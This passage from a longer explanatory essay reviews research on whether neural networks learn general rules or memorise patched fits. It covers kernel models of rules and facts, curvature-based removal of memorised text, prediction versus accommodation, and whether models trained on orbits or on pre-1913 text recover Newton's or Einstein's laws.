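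The positive exponent α means that evidence accumulates more slowly than the data. If α were 0.5, doubling the complexity penalty would quadruple the training needed before memorising took over. Wurgaft and colleagues predicted that the training needed would grow faster than the number of urns, and it did. They note that if memorising and generalising come to make nearly the same predictions, ΔL approaches zero and the switch to memorising may never happen.

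The formula matched the networks' predictions closely with only three fitted constants per setting. On average, R² was 0.97 for linear regression, rank correlation was 0.97 for the urns, and agreement was 0.92 for classification. Wider networks memorised more, and the fitted β fell as width increased. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that larger models may penalise complexity less.

This is a direct test of a trade-off between fit and description length, but it depends heavily on β. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that the complexity of implementing a predictor in a Transformer is a power of its description length, and they call this a crucial limitation. The fitted β could reflect storage space, ease of learning or both. The tasks also allow only two serious strategies, whereas ordinary text offers many partial rules, each with its own exceptions. Finally, the formula covers only sequences from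 the training tasks.

### A rule and its exceptions in one network

A network can sometimes learn a rule and also memorize individual facts, much as English speakers add "-ed" to most verbs and still remember "went". In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) work out mathematically when one learner can do both.

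Each input x is a list of d random numbers, drawn independently from a normal distribution. A hidden list of d weights, w*, defines the rule. The labels are

- y = sign(w* · x / √d), with probability 1 − ε (a rule item)
- y = +1 or −1 at random, with probability ε (a fact)

The learner sees n items but not w*, and it has no information about which items are facts. It chooses a function f that minimises

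Σ loss(y, f(x)) + (λ/2) × r(f)

where r measures the size of the function's weights and λ sets the strength of regularisation. Farné and colleagues then measure two errors: how often the learner gives the wrong label for the facts in the training set, and how often it breaks the rule on new inputs. Their results hold in the limit where n and d are both very large and n/d is fixed.

A linear learner with one weight for each of the d input numbers can fit at most two items per weight if every label is random. If only 10% of the items are facts with random labels, Farné and colleagues' formula gives a limit of about 3.8 items per weight, because the other labels follow a rule that the learner can represent. But even when a linear learner can fit every item, it can't both store the facts and learn the rule well, because moving its single set of weights to fit the random labels moves them away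 from the rule.

Kernel methods get around this problem. A kernel K measures how similar two inputs are, and the prediction for an input is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training items. Farné and colleagues treat kernels as the limit of a very wide network whose first layer stays fixed and random. Two different random inputs with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so their normalised overlap is close to 0. The overlap of an input with itself is 1. Only two features of the kernel therefore matter:

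μ₁² = K′(0) and μ⋆² = K(1) − K(0) − K′(0)

The first, μ₁², is the response to slight overlaps between different inputs, which lets the learner pick up the rule. The second, μ⋆², is the extra similarity an input has to itself. It lets the learner store the label of one training item with almost no effect on its predictions for others.

For the squared-error loss, regularisation and μ⋆² have the same effect on predictions for new inputs, because both add a constant to each item's similarity to itself when the learner solves for its weights. Only their sum matters. Farné and colleagues' formula for the best λ amounts to choosing

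μ⋆² + λ = μ₁² × (π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

or setting λ as close to zero as possible if μ⋆² is already too large. The bracket compares the variation in the labels that a linear function cannot explain with the variation it can. With 10% facts it is about 0.94.

Extra self-similarity lets the learner recall the stored label, whereas λ makes its fit imperfect. The table shows examples for μ₁² = 1 and 10% facts.

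| μ⋆² | Best λ for new inputs | Error on new inputs | Recall of facts at that λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear learner) | 0.94 | Lowest for squared-error loss | Poor |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | Lowest for squared-error loss | Imperfect |
| 0.94 | Close to 0 | Lowest for squared-error loss | Perfect |
| 1.5 | Close to 0 | Higher | Perfect |

At one balance, the learner stores every fact and still follows the rule as well as any of these learners can. With n/d at about 2.2, its error on new inputs is 20.8%, compared with 20.1% for the best possible method. If μ⋆² is smaller, increasing λ from zero makes the learner follow the rule better at first and then worse, while recall worsens throughout. With the hinge loss, another common choice, the best λ for the rule reduces recall at every setting that comes closest to the lowest error.

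A learner that stores facts still improves with more data, but slowly. Under squared-error loss, its error on new inputs eventually falls in proportion to 1/√(n/d), whatever the kernel and λ, while the best possible error falls in proportion to 1/(n/d). Halving the error therefore takes four times as much data instead of twice as much. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network can match the faster rate and also store the facts.

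The same mechanism would store patches on a wrong rule. With λ close to zero, the learner fits every training label exactly, so the self-similarity term makes up any difference between the label and the linear prediction. If the true rule is not linear, the linear part can only approximate it, and the learner stores the cases that the approximation gets wrong. The training data also doesn't mark which items are facts. As Farné and colleagues note, the labels look exactly like those of a rule with a fraction ε/2 flipped by mistake. With ε = 4%, this matches the running example, in which the record has 2% recording errors.

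Farné and colleagues also experimented with CIFAR10 photographs. The labels followed a rule for cats and dogs (+1 for cats, −1 for dogs) and were random for cars. The training set had 6,144 photographs, including 1,228 cars. After training two image-recognition networks without regularisation, they refitted only the last layer of each, using different values of λ. In the four-layer network, the version with the lowest error on new cats and dogs still reproduced the label of every car. In the two-layer network, the version with the lowest error on new cats and dogs got some of the car labels wrong.

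This suggests that training can find a good balance by itself, although Farné and colleagues don't claim that depth alone explains the difference. The photographs also make the task easier, because cars look nothing like cats or dogs, so a network can keep the arbitrary labels apart by subject. Exceptions to a rule, such as a cat with a dog's label, would be a harder test.

### Separating recitation from reasoning in the weights

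If one network holds both rules and stored items, it might be possible to remove the stored items and see what remains. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues try this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), using curvature, a measure of how sharply the loss rises as the weights move in a given direction.

Earlier research had linked memorised items to high curvature. Merullo and colleagues found that the pattern reverses when they average over many items, because each memorised item depends on its own directions. A direction with a curvature of 1,000 for a single item in a million and zero for the rest has an average of 0.001, while a direction with a curvature of 1 for every item has an average of 1. Directions that many items share therefore rank above those that serve only a few.

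A large model has too many directions to measure the curvature exactly. Merullo and colleagues approximate it for each weight matrix from how the matrix's inputs vary together and how the gradients at its output vary together. They then rank the components by estimated curvature. Their edit keeps the highest ones until they account for a chosen share of the total and sets the rest to zero.

One experiment used OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters whose training text is public. A passage counted as memorised if the model, given 64 tokens, continued with exactly the next 48. In one layer, the lower half of the components responded 23.1% more strongly to memorised passages than to others, while the top tenth responded 26% more strongly to the others.

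Removing the low-curvature components greatly reduced recitation, even of passages that the edit had not targeted. On those passages it worked better than an earlier method that requires a list of what to remove, and it did less damage to the model's predictions of ordinary text. The model became worse at recalling facts and at arithmetic. It could still answer questions about a passage it was given, and it kept its ability to reason logically, which in some cases improved.

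The loss of arithmetic complicates using this method to separate rules from stored answers. The model may have stored many sums one by one, or it might use a genuine procedure for arithmetic that few passages need, which would also have low average curvature. Merullo and colleagues suggest that both arithmetic and factual recall rely on specialised directions, whether or not the model has memorised the particular examples. Because the method ranks components by how widely the model uses them, a patch on a wrong rule, a birthday and a seldom-used rule could all rank low.

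### When a capacity limit favours the right rule

Suppose an ideally trained network has no spare capacity, and its training text contains both the 1,000 outcomes and a long list of birthdays. The 40-bit wrong rule takes 178 bits with its 20 exceptions, while the right rule takes 60. Both fit the outcomes, but the right rule frees 118 bits, enough to store about 14 more birthdays. The network can then predict more of its training text, which lowers its loss. The capacity limit therefore favors the simpler rule here, as a simplicity prior would.

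If the same network has spare capacity, it can store the patched rule and all the birthdays. The loss is then the same with either rule, so the capacity limit does not favour the right one. An explicit MDL penalty would still favour the right rule by 118 bits. In ordinary training, any preference would have to come from something else, such as weight decay or how quickly the network learns each solution.

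Even a full network favours the right rule only if training can find it. Suppose training has found only the wrong rule, which needs a list of 20 exceptions. That list takes 138 bits, about the same as 16 birthdays, and the network has room for only one or the other. Loss is lower if the network stores whichever list saves more bits over the whole training text, which depends mostly on how often each item appears. If the exceptions come up every day and the birthdays only once, the network should keep the exceptions rather than the birthdays.

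## Evidence from trained models on new and already known data

Researchers usually test whether a finished model has learned a rule by giving it new items, but these often resemble the training data so closely that success on them may add little evidence. Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, ask whether the correct outputs of trained models count as predictions in the sense that philosophers contrast with accommodation.

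### When a correct output counts as a prediction

Pizzochero and Ratti adapt White's definitions, in which a theory accommodates a datum if someone designed it to entail that datum. Training selects one setting of the weights from all those the architecture allows, and this selection takes the place of design. Once the weights are fixed, so is the output for every input, and in that sense a model M entails an output y for an input x. A correct output is then

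- an accommodation, if training selected M to entail y for that x
- a prediction, if training did not select M to entail y for that x

Pizzochero and Ratti think that not every correct answer on an unseen input is a prediction under these definitions, because training selects a model for the patterns in its data and not for its answers to individual inputs.

This notion of a pattern comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who in 1991 discussed pictures made of 900 black or white dots. Listing the dots one by one takes 900 bits. If the picture shows five evenly spaced black bars, giving the number and size of the bars is shorter. Dennett calls a pattern real if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot list, and a random picture has no such description.

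Pizzochero and Ratti count a correct output on an unseen input as pure accommodation if the input comes from the same source as the training data, because it contains the same real patterns. An input from a different source shares only some of those patterns, so a correct output on it is partly accommodation and partly prediction. Pure prediction would need an input that shares no patterns with the training data, and the output could then be correct only by luck. They conclude that most correct outputs are closer to accommodation than to prediction.

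Dennett's condition is close to the definition of a compressed model and excludes the lookup table for the same reason. It does not exclude the patched or reversed rules of the running example, because they are also far shorter than the table. Freeborn, who also starts from Dennett, adds that the description must support predictions clearly better than chance, but the wrong rule meets this condition too, since it is right on 98% of new items. A network could therefore learn either the right rule or the patched one, and its correct answer on item 1,001 would be an accommodation in both cases, so this classification does not settle whether a fit is gerrymandered.

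### Testing a classifier at a second hospital

To illustrate their account, Pizzochero and Ratti trained ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, to detect breast cancer that has spread to lymph nodes. The images were small patches cut from slides at two Dutch hospitals, which prepare and stain their slides differently. They trained the network on up to 32,000 patches from one hospital and held out two of that hospital's ten slides.

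The performance measure was AUC, the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen cancerous patch a higher probability than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Over five training runs, the average AUC was 0.98 on the held-out slides and 0.94 on all 34,904 patches from the other hospital.

A table of the training labels would have scored 0.5 on both the held-out slides and the second hospital's slides, so the network's result on the held-out slides is enough to rule out pure memorisation. Ruling out a shortcut based on the first hospital's stain requires the second hospital's slides, because the held-out slides have the same stain as the training slides. The small drop in score at the second hospital suggests that most of the network's success does not depend on one hospital's methods.

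Pizzochero and Ratti agree that this kind of test should raise confidence in a model, even though they classify most of the successes as accommodations. They therefore reject the view that only predictions can strongly confirm a model. They judge a model by whether it keeps working when irrelevant patterns change.

### The prediction score

Since nobody can list an input's real patterns directly, Pizzochero and Ratti measure how far the input lies from the training data inside the network. Just before its final layer, the network turns each patch into a list of 512 numbers. They scale each list to length 1, call it z(x), and find the k training inputs x₁, ..., x_k whose lists are nearest. The prediction score is the average distance to those neighbours, divided by √2:

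S = (1/√2) × (1/k) × Σ ‖z(x) − z(x_j)‖, summed over j = 1 to k

None of the 512 numbers is negative, so two lists can be at most a right angle apart, a distance of √2. The score therefore runs from 0, when the input coincides with its neighbours, to 1, when it is perpendicular to all of them. With one neighbour, a score of 0.11 means an angle of about 9 degrees.

For the second hospital's patches at k = 10, the median score was 0.11 for correct outputs and 0.19 for incorrect ones. Nine in ten correct outputs scored below 0.21. Among correct outputs, higher scores were associated with lower network confidence, with a rank correlation of −0.85 at k = 100. Pizzochero and Ratti conclude that the outputs most like predictions are the most likely to be wrong.

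The same measurement was repeated on ESM-2, a 650-million-parameter protein language model that fills in hidden amino acids. Its training data date from 2021 or earlier, so the test used 300 proteins from database entries created in 2026, with 15% of each sequence hidden. A random sample of 10,000 older sequences stood in for the training set, and this substitution can only raise the scores. The median score over 5,583 correct outputs was 0.17 at k = 10.

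| Median score of correct outputs | k = 1 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue, same hospital | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Tissue, other hospital | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| ESM-2, proteins added in 2026 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

The first two rows are a problem for the score. Pizzochero and Ratti classify the first row as pure accommodations and the second as mixed cases, yet the medians are almost the same. They take this as further evidence that the outputs at the second hospital are mostly accommodations, but a score that barely responds to a change of stain would give the same figures. If pure accommodation can score 0.18, a low score is also hard to interpret by itself. And if the score is only for comparisons, as they say, a median of 0.11 doesn't show that accommodation dominates.

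This may be because the score uses the network's own representation. Training a classifier tends to bring inputs with the same label together in the last layers. If a network mapped every cancerous patch to one point and every healthy patch to another, every patch from any hospital would score 0, however unusual it looked and however general the network's rule was. The score measures how similarly the network treats two inputs, which can differ from how similar they are. The same problem arises when a network is used to evaluate hypotheses about its own training data. A representation from a separate network, trained on other images, would be a fairer test.

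Leaving out incorrect outputs also lowers the median, because they score higher. For ESM-2, Pizzochero and Ratti give scores only for correct outputs, so these can't be compared with scores for its errors. Each protein has a single score, so a surprising answer in a familiar protein is counted as just as familiar as an easy one. Pizzochero and Ratti also point out that most new database entries are relatives of old ones. Distance from the training data helps to predict errors at the second hospital, which is the more useful result.

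### Whether general relativity would also be accommodation

The argument could apply too broadly. General relativity's most famous prediction, that the sun bends starlight, might also count as an accommodation, because the data available to Einstein already reflected the structure of gravity.

Pizzochero and Ratti reply that two principles, as well as data, constrained Einstein's choice of theory. Under the equivalence principle, gravity is locally indistinguishable from acceleration, and general covariance requires the laws to take the same form in all coordinate systems. The part of the starlight result that comes from these principles is a prediction. A network's only other constraints are generic, such as its architecture, so nearly everything it entails about a new input comes from its data.

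This reply depends on a sharper distinction between principles and data than there is, since the equivalence principle itself builds on the old observation that all bodies fall at the same rate. A simplicity prior, by contrast, is a generic constraint. If someone used one to find the 60-bit rule from the first 500 outcomes, the rule's success on the other 500 would count as accommodation on this account, even though those outcomes are use-novel and would expose most patched rules. The reply explains why Einstein's theory differs from a trained network, but it provides no way to tell a good network from a patched one.

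### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

Another kind of test checks whether what a model learned in training helps it with a new task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied this test to planetary orbits in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* Kepler described the orbits as ellipses, and Newton later derived them from a law of gravity that also applies to other problems. A network that had learned Newton's law should be able to use it for more than predicting orbits.

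A Transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, made predictions with an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems it had not seen. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet stays where it is.

Their inductive bias probe then looks at how the network generalises from a little new data:

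1. Create 100 small data sets in which each output depends only on the physical state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Train a separate copy of the network on each data set.
3. Check whether the copies give similar answers for similar states and different answers for different states, as an oracle does when it receives the state directly.

The network did badly. It often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in very similar ones.

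Vafa and colleagues also trained the network to predict the strength of the gravitational force. They then applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to five samples of its predictions. In the formulas, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them.

| Source | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Sample 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
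| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

The same search on the oracle's predictions found Newton's law in all five samples. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network has piecemeal heuristics and behaves as if a different law held in each sample.

### A gerrymandered fit or a failed probe

The network predicts new orbits, so it has certainly not stored a table of them. The five formulas are weaker evidence of a patchwork than they appear. All five describe one network's predictions on different samples, and three of them leave out distance. They show that no short formula fits those predictions well. The network could hold many local rules, or it could have failed to learn the new task properly.

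The oracle also had an advantage because it received each planet's mass directly. The network could hardly infer that mass from the positions, since it has almost no effect on the planet's orbit around a much heavier star. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the network two labelled points from every test system. Two other tests avoid it. In one, on our own solar system, they rescaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the masses, and the predictions were still poor. In the other, they trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both masses affect the motion. Symbolic regression then gave m₁ / e^r, which is simpler but still wrong.

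The network therefore seems not to have learned Newton's law, but it may have learned another regularity that is sufficient for its training task rather than a gerrymandered fit. Vafa and colleagues found signs of this in the board game Othello. Networks trained to predict moves made legal moves more than 99% of the time. When trained further to reconstruct the board, they often got it wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. They had apparently learned the parts of the board that matter for the next move. This knowledge was also useful for the new task of saying which player has more pieces. A pretrained Transformer was 95.6% accurate, compared with 75.4% for one given the same further training without pretraining.

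In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own randomly initialised representation, so the network had to learn which bins are next to each other. The best linear prediction of position from the trained representations had an R² of only about 0.86. Without accurate positions, a network cannot calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

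Liu and colleagues trained new networks on continuous coordinates and added noise to the past positions so that the networks learned to correct small errors. They varied how many past positions a network could use and tested which quantities a linear formula could recover from its internal activity.

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
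| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network fits an ellipse, as Kepler did, when it has a long memory, but represents forces, as Newton did, when its memory is short. The long-memory network predicts better because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise, so training for predictive accuracy alone would not favour the force-based model.

The short memory also builds in much of the answer. Over a small time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

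next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (Δt)²

To predict the next position accurately from only two positions, a network must in effect calculate the acceleration, which here is the force per unit of mass. Liu and colleagues therefore show that a well-chosen constraint can lead a network to Newton's quantities, but the people who chose the constraint already knew that two positions are enough under Newton's law.

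Kepler's and Newton's accounts differ little in description length on these data. Every simulated planet orbits an identical star and starts at its closest point to that star, so both accounts need three numbers per orbit. Kepler's uses the size, elongation and orientation of the ellipse, and Newton's uses two starting coordinates and a speed. Newton's law saves many more bits once the data include other things that gravity affects, but a simplicity prior applied to orbits alone would do little to favor it.

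Liu and colleagues did not show that the original network had learned ellipses, since they trained different networks on simpler data. Freeborn suggests that networks may learn something between one general law and a lookup table. His "fractured understanding hypothesis" is that they often learn real regularities but spread them over fragments that each work locally. Such fragments can still compress data. Freeborn trained a network of a kind that always builds its surface from flat pieces, using 697 parameters to approximate a curved surface from 262,144 points. At 32 bits per parameter, the network takes up less than a tenth of a bit per point. Being made of pieces does not make a fit gerrymandered if it has far fewer pieces than cases, though it may fail where it had no data.

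More recent and much larger systems also predict well while explaining little. In *EurekaBench* (2026), AI agents run long series of experiments and propose mechanisms for what they observe, in fields such as plasma physics and ice-shelf flow. The agents' mechanisms predicted more accurately than those of human scientists but yielded far fewer scientific insights. Insight is harder to score than accuracy, so the size of the gap in insight is less certain than its direction.

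### Tests on material the model has already seen

All these tests depend on knowing what data the model was trained on, which is often unclear for commercial language models. *InquiTree* (2026) tests agents on research problems drawn from 30 published papers and compares their results on papers published before and after each model's training cutoff. Every model except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on the later papers.

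Stored answers would explain the higher scores on older papers, but so would broader familiarity with their topics. The later papers might also be harder, and with 30 papers, a few difficult ones could change the result. Some of the cutoff dates are estimates, and a paper's date is only a rough guide to whether a model has seen its contents. The result is a reason not to take scores on older papers at face value, but it does not show how much of those scores came from recall.

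A model may also fail to use a law it has learned. Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. The masses stay constant within one solar system, so under Newton's law a single known force is enough to calculate the rest. The models' training text contained a great deal of physics, but most of their estimates were poor. The experiment covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have appeared since.

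### Models with a historical cutoff

Training a model only on text written before some date keeps later discoveries out of its weights. This implements the repair in which the judge never sees the evidence. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, on 54 billion tokens of English text dated 1700 to 1913.

One check of the cutoff measured how many bits the model needs to encode descriptions of 2,344 historical events. Descriptions of events after the cutoff took more bits per byte, whereas a modern model, Llama-3.1-8B, needed a comparatively steady number across the centuries. These bit counts give a rough estimate of the missing P(E) in the old-evidence problem, but unfamiliar words such as "television" would also raise the counts, however likely the event itself seemed.

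Keeping later knowledge out of historical training text is difficult because scanned books carry library stamps, catalogue notes and modern introductions. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931. Despite filtering, the model learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Even a short leak could spoil a test of whether a model can discover a theory, since a single sentence can state the principle behind the theory.

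Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Levine and colleagues raise this as an open question. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) proposes giving such a model only the earlier observations and some consistency requirements, and mentions a recent attempt called Machina Mirabilis. It also suggests testing systems in artificial worlds with hidden laws. If the systems found those laws but discovered nothing comparable in real physics, the reason might be that the remaining physical laws are complex or untestable.

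Levine and colleagues report much smaller discoveries. They gave their models example programs in Python, a language created decades after the cutoff, and asked for new ones. All the correct answers were simple one-line programs or slight changes to the examples. In the best case, the model was given a function that shifts each letter forward by five places and wrote the function that undoes it by changing a plus sign to a minus. This is a very small edit, though it takes some grasp of inverse operations.

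If these models fail to find relativity, that is only weak evidence against a simplicity prior, because they would probably fail even if their training strongly favoured short theories. They struggle with school science. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test where guessing gets about 25%, Luo and colleagues report 27.9% for TypewriterLM and 35.6% for talkie, compared with 51.6% for Qwen3-4B, a small modern model.

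A stronger model with a 1911 cutoff would offer a clean test of patching. Its training text could include the shift in Mercury's perihelion, so it could accommodate the shift by adding a correction to Newton's law. The measurements of starlight bending near the sun were not made until 1919, and there would be no particular reason to expect a correction built for Mercury alone to match them. If the training text included Einstein's papers, though, the model would start with a large part of his theory, because he published the equivalence principle in 1907.
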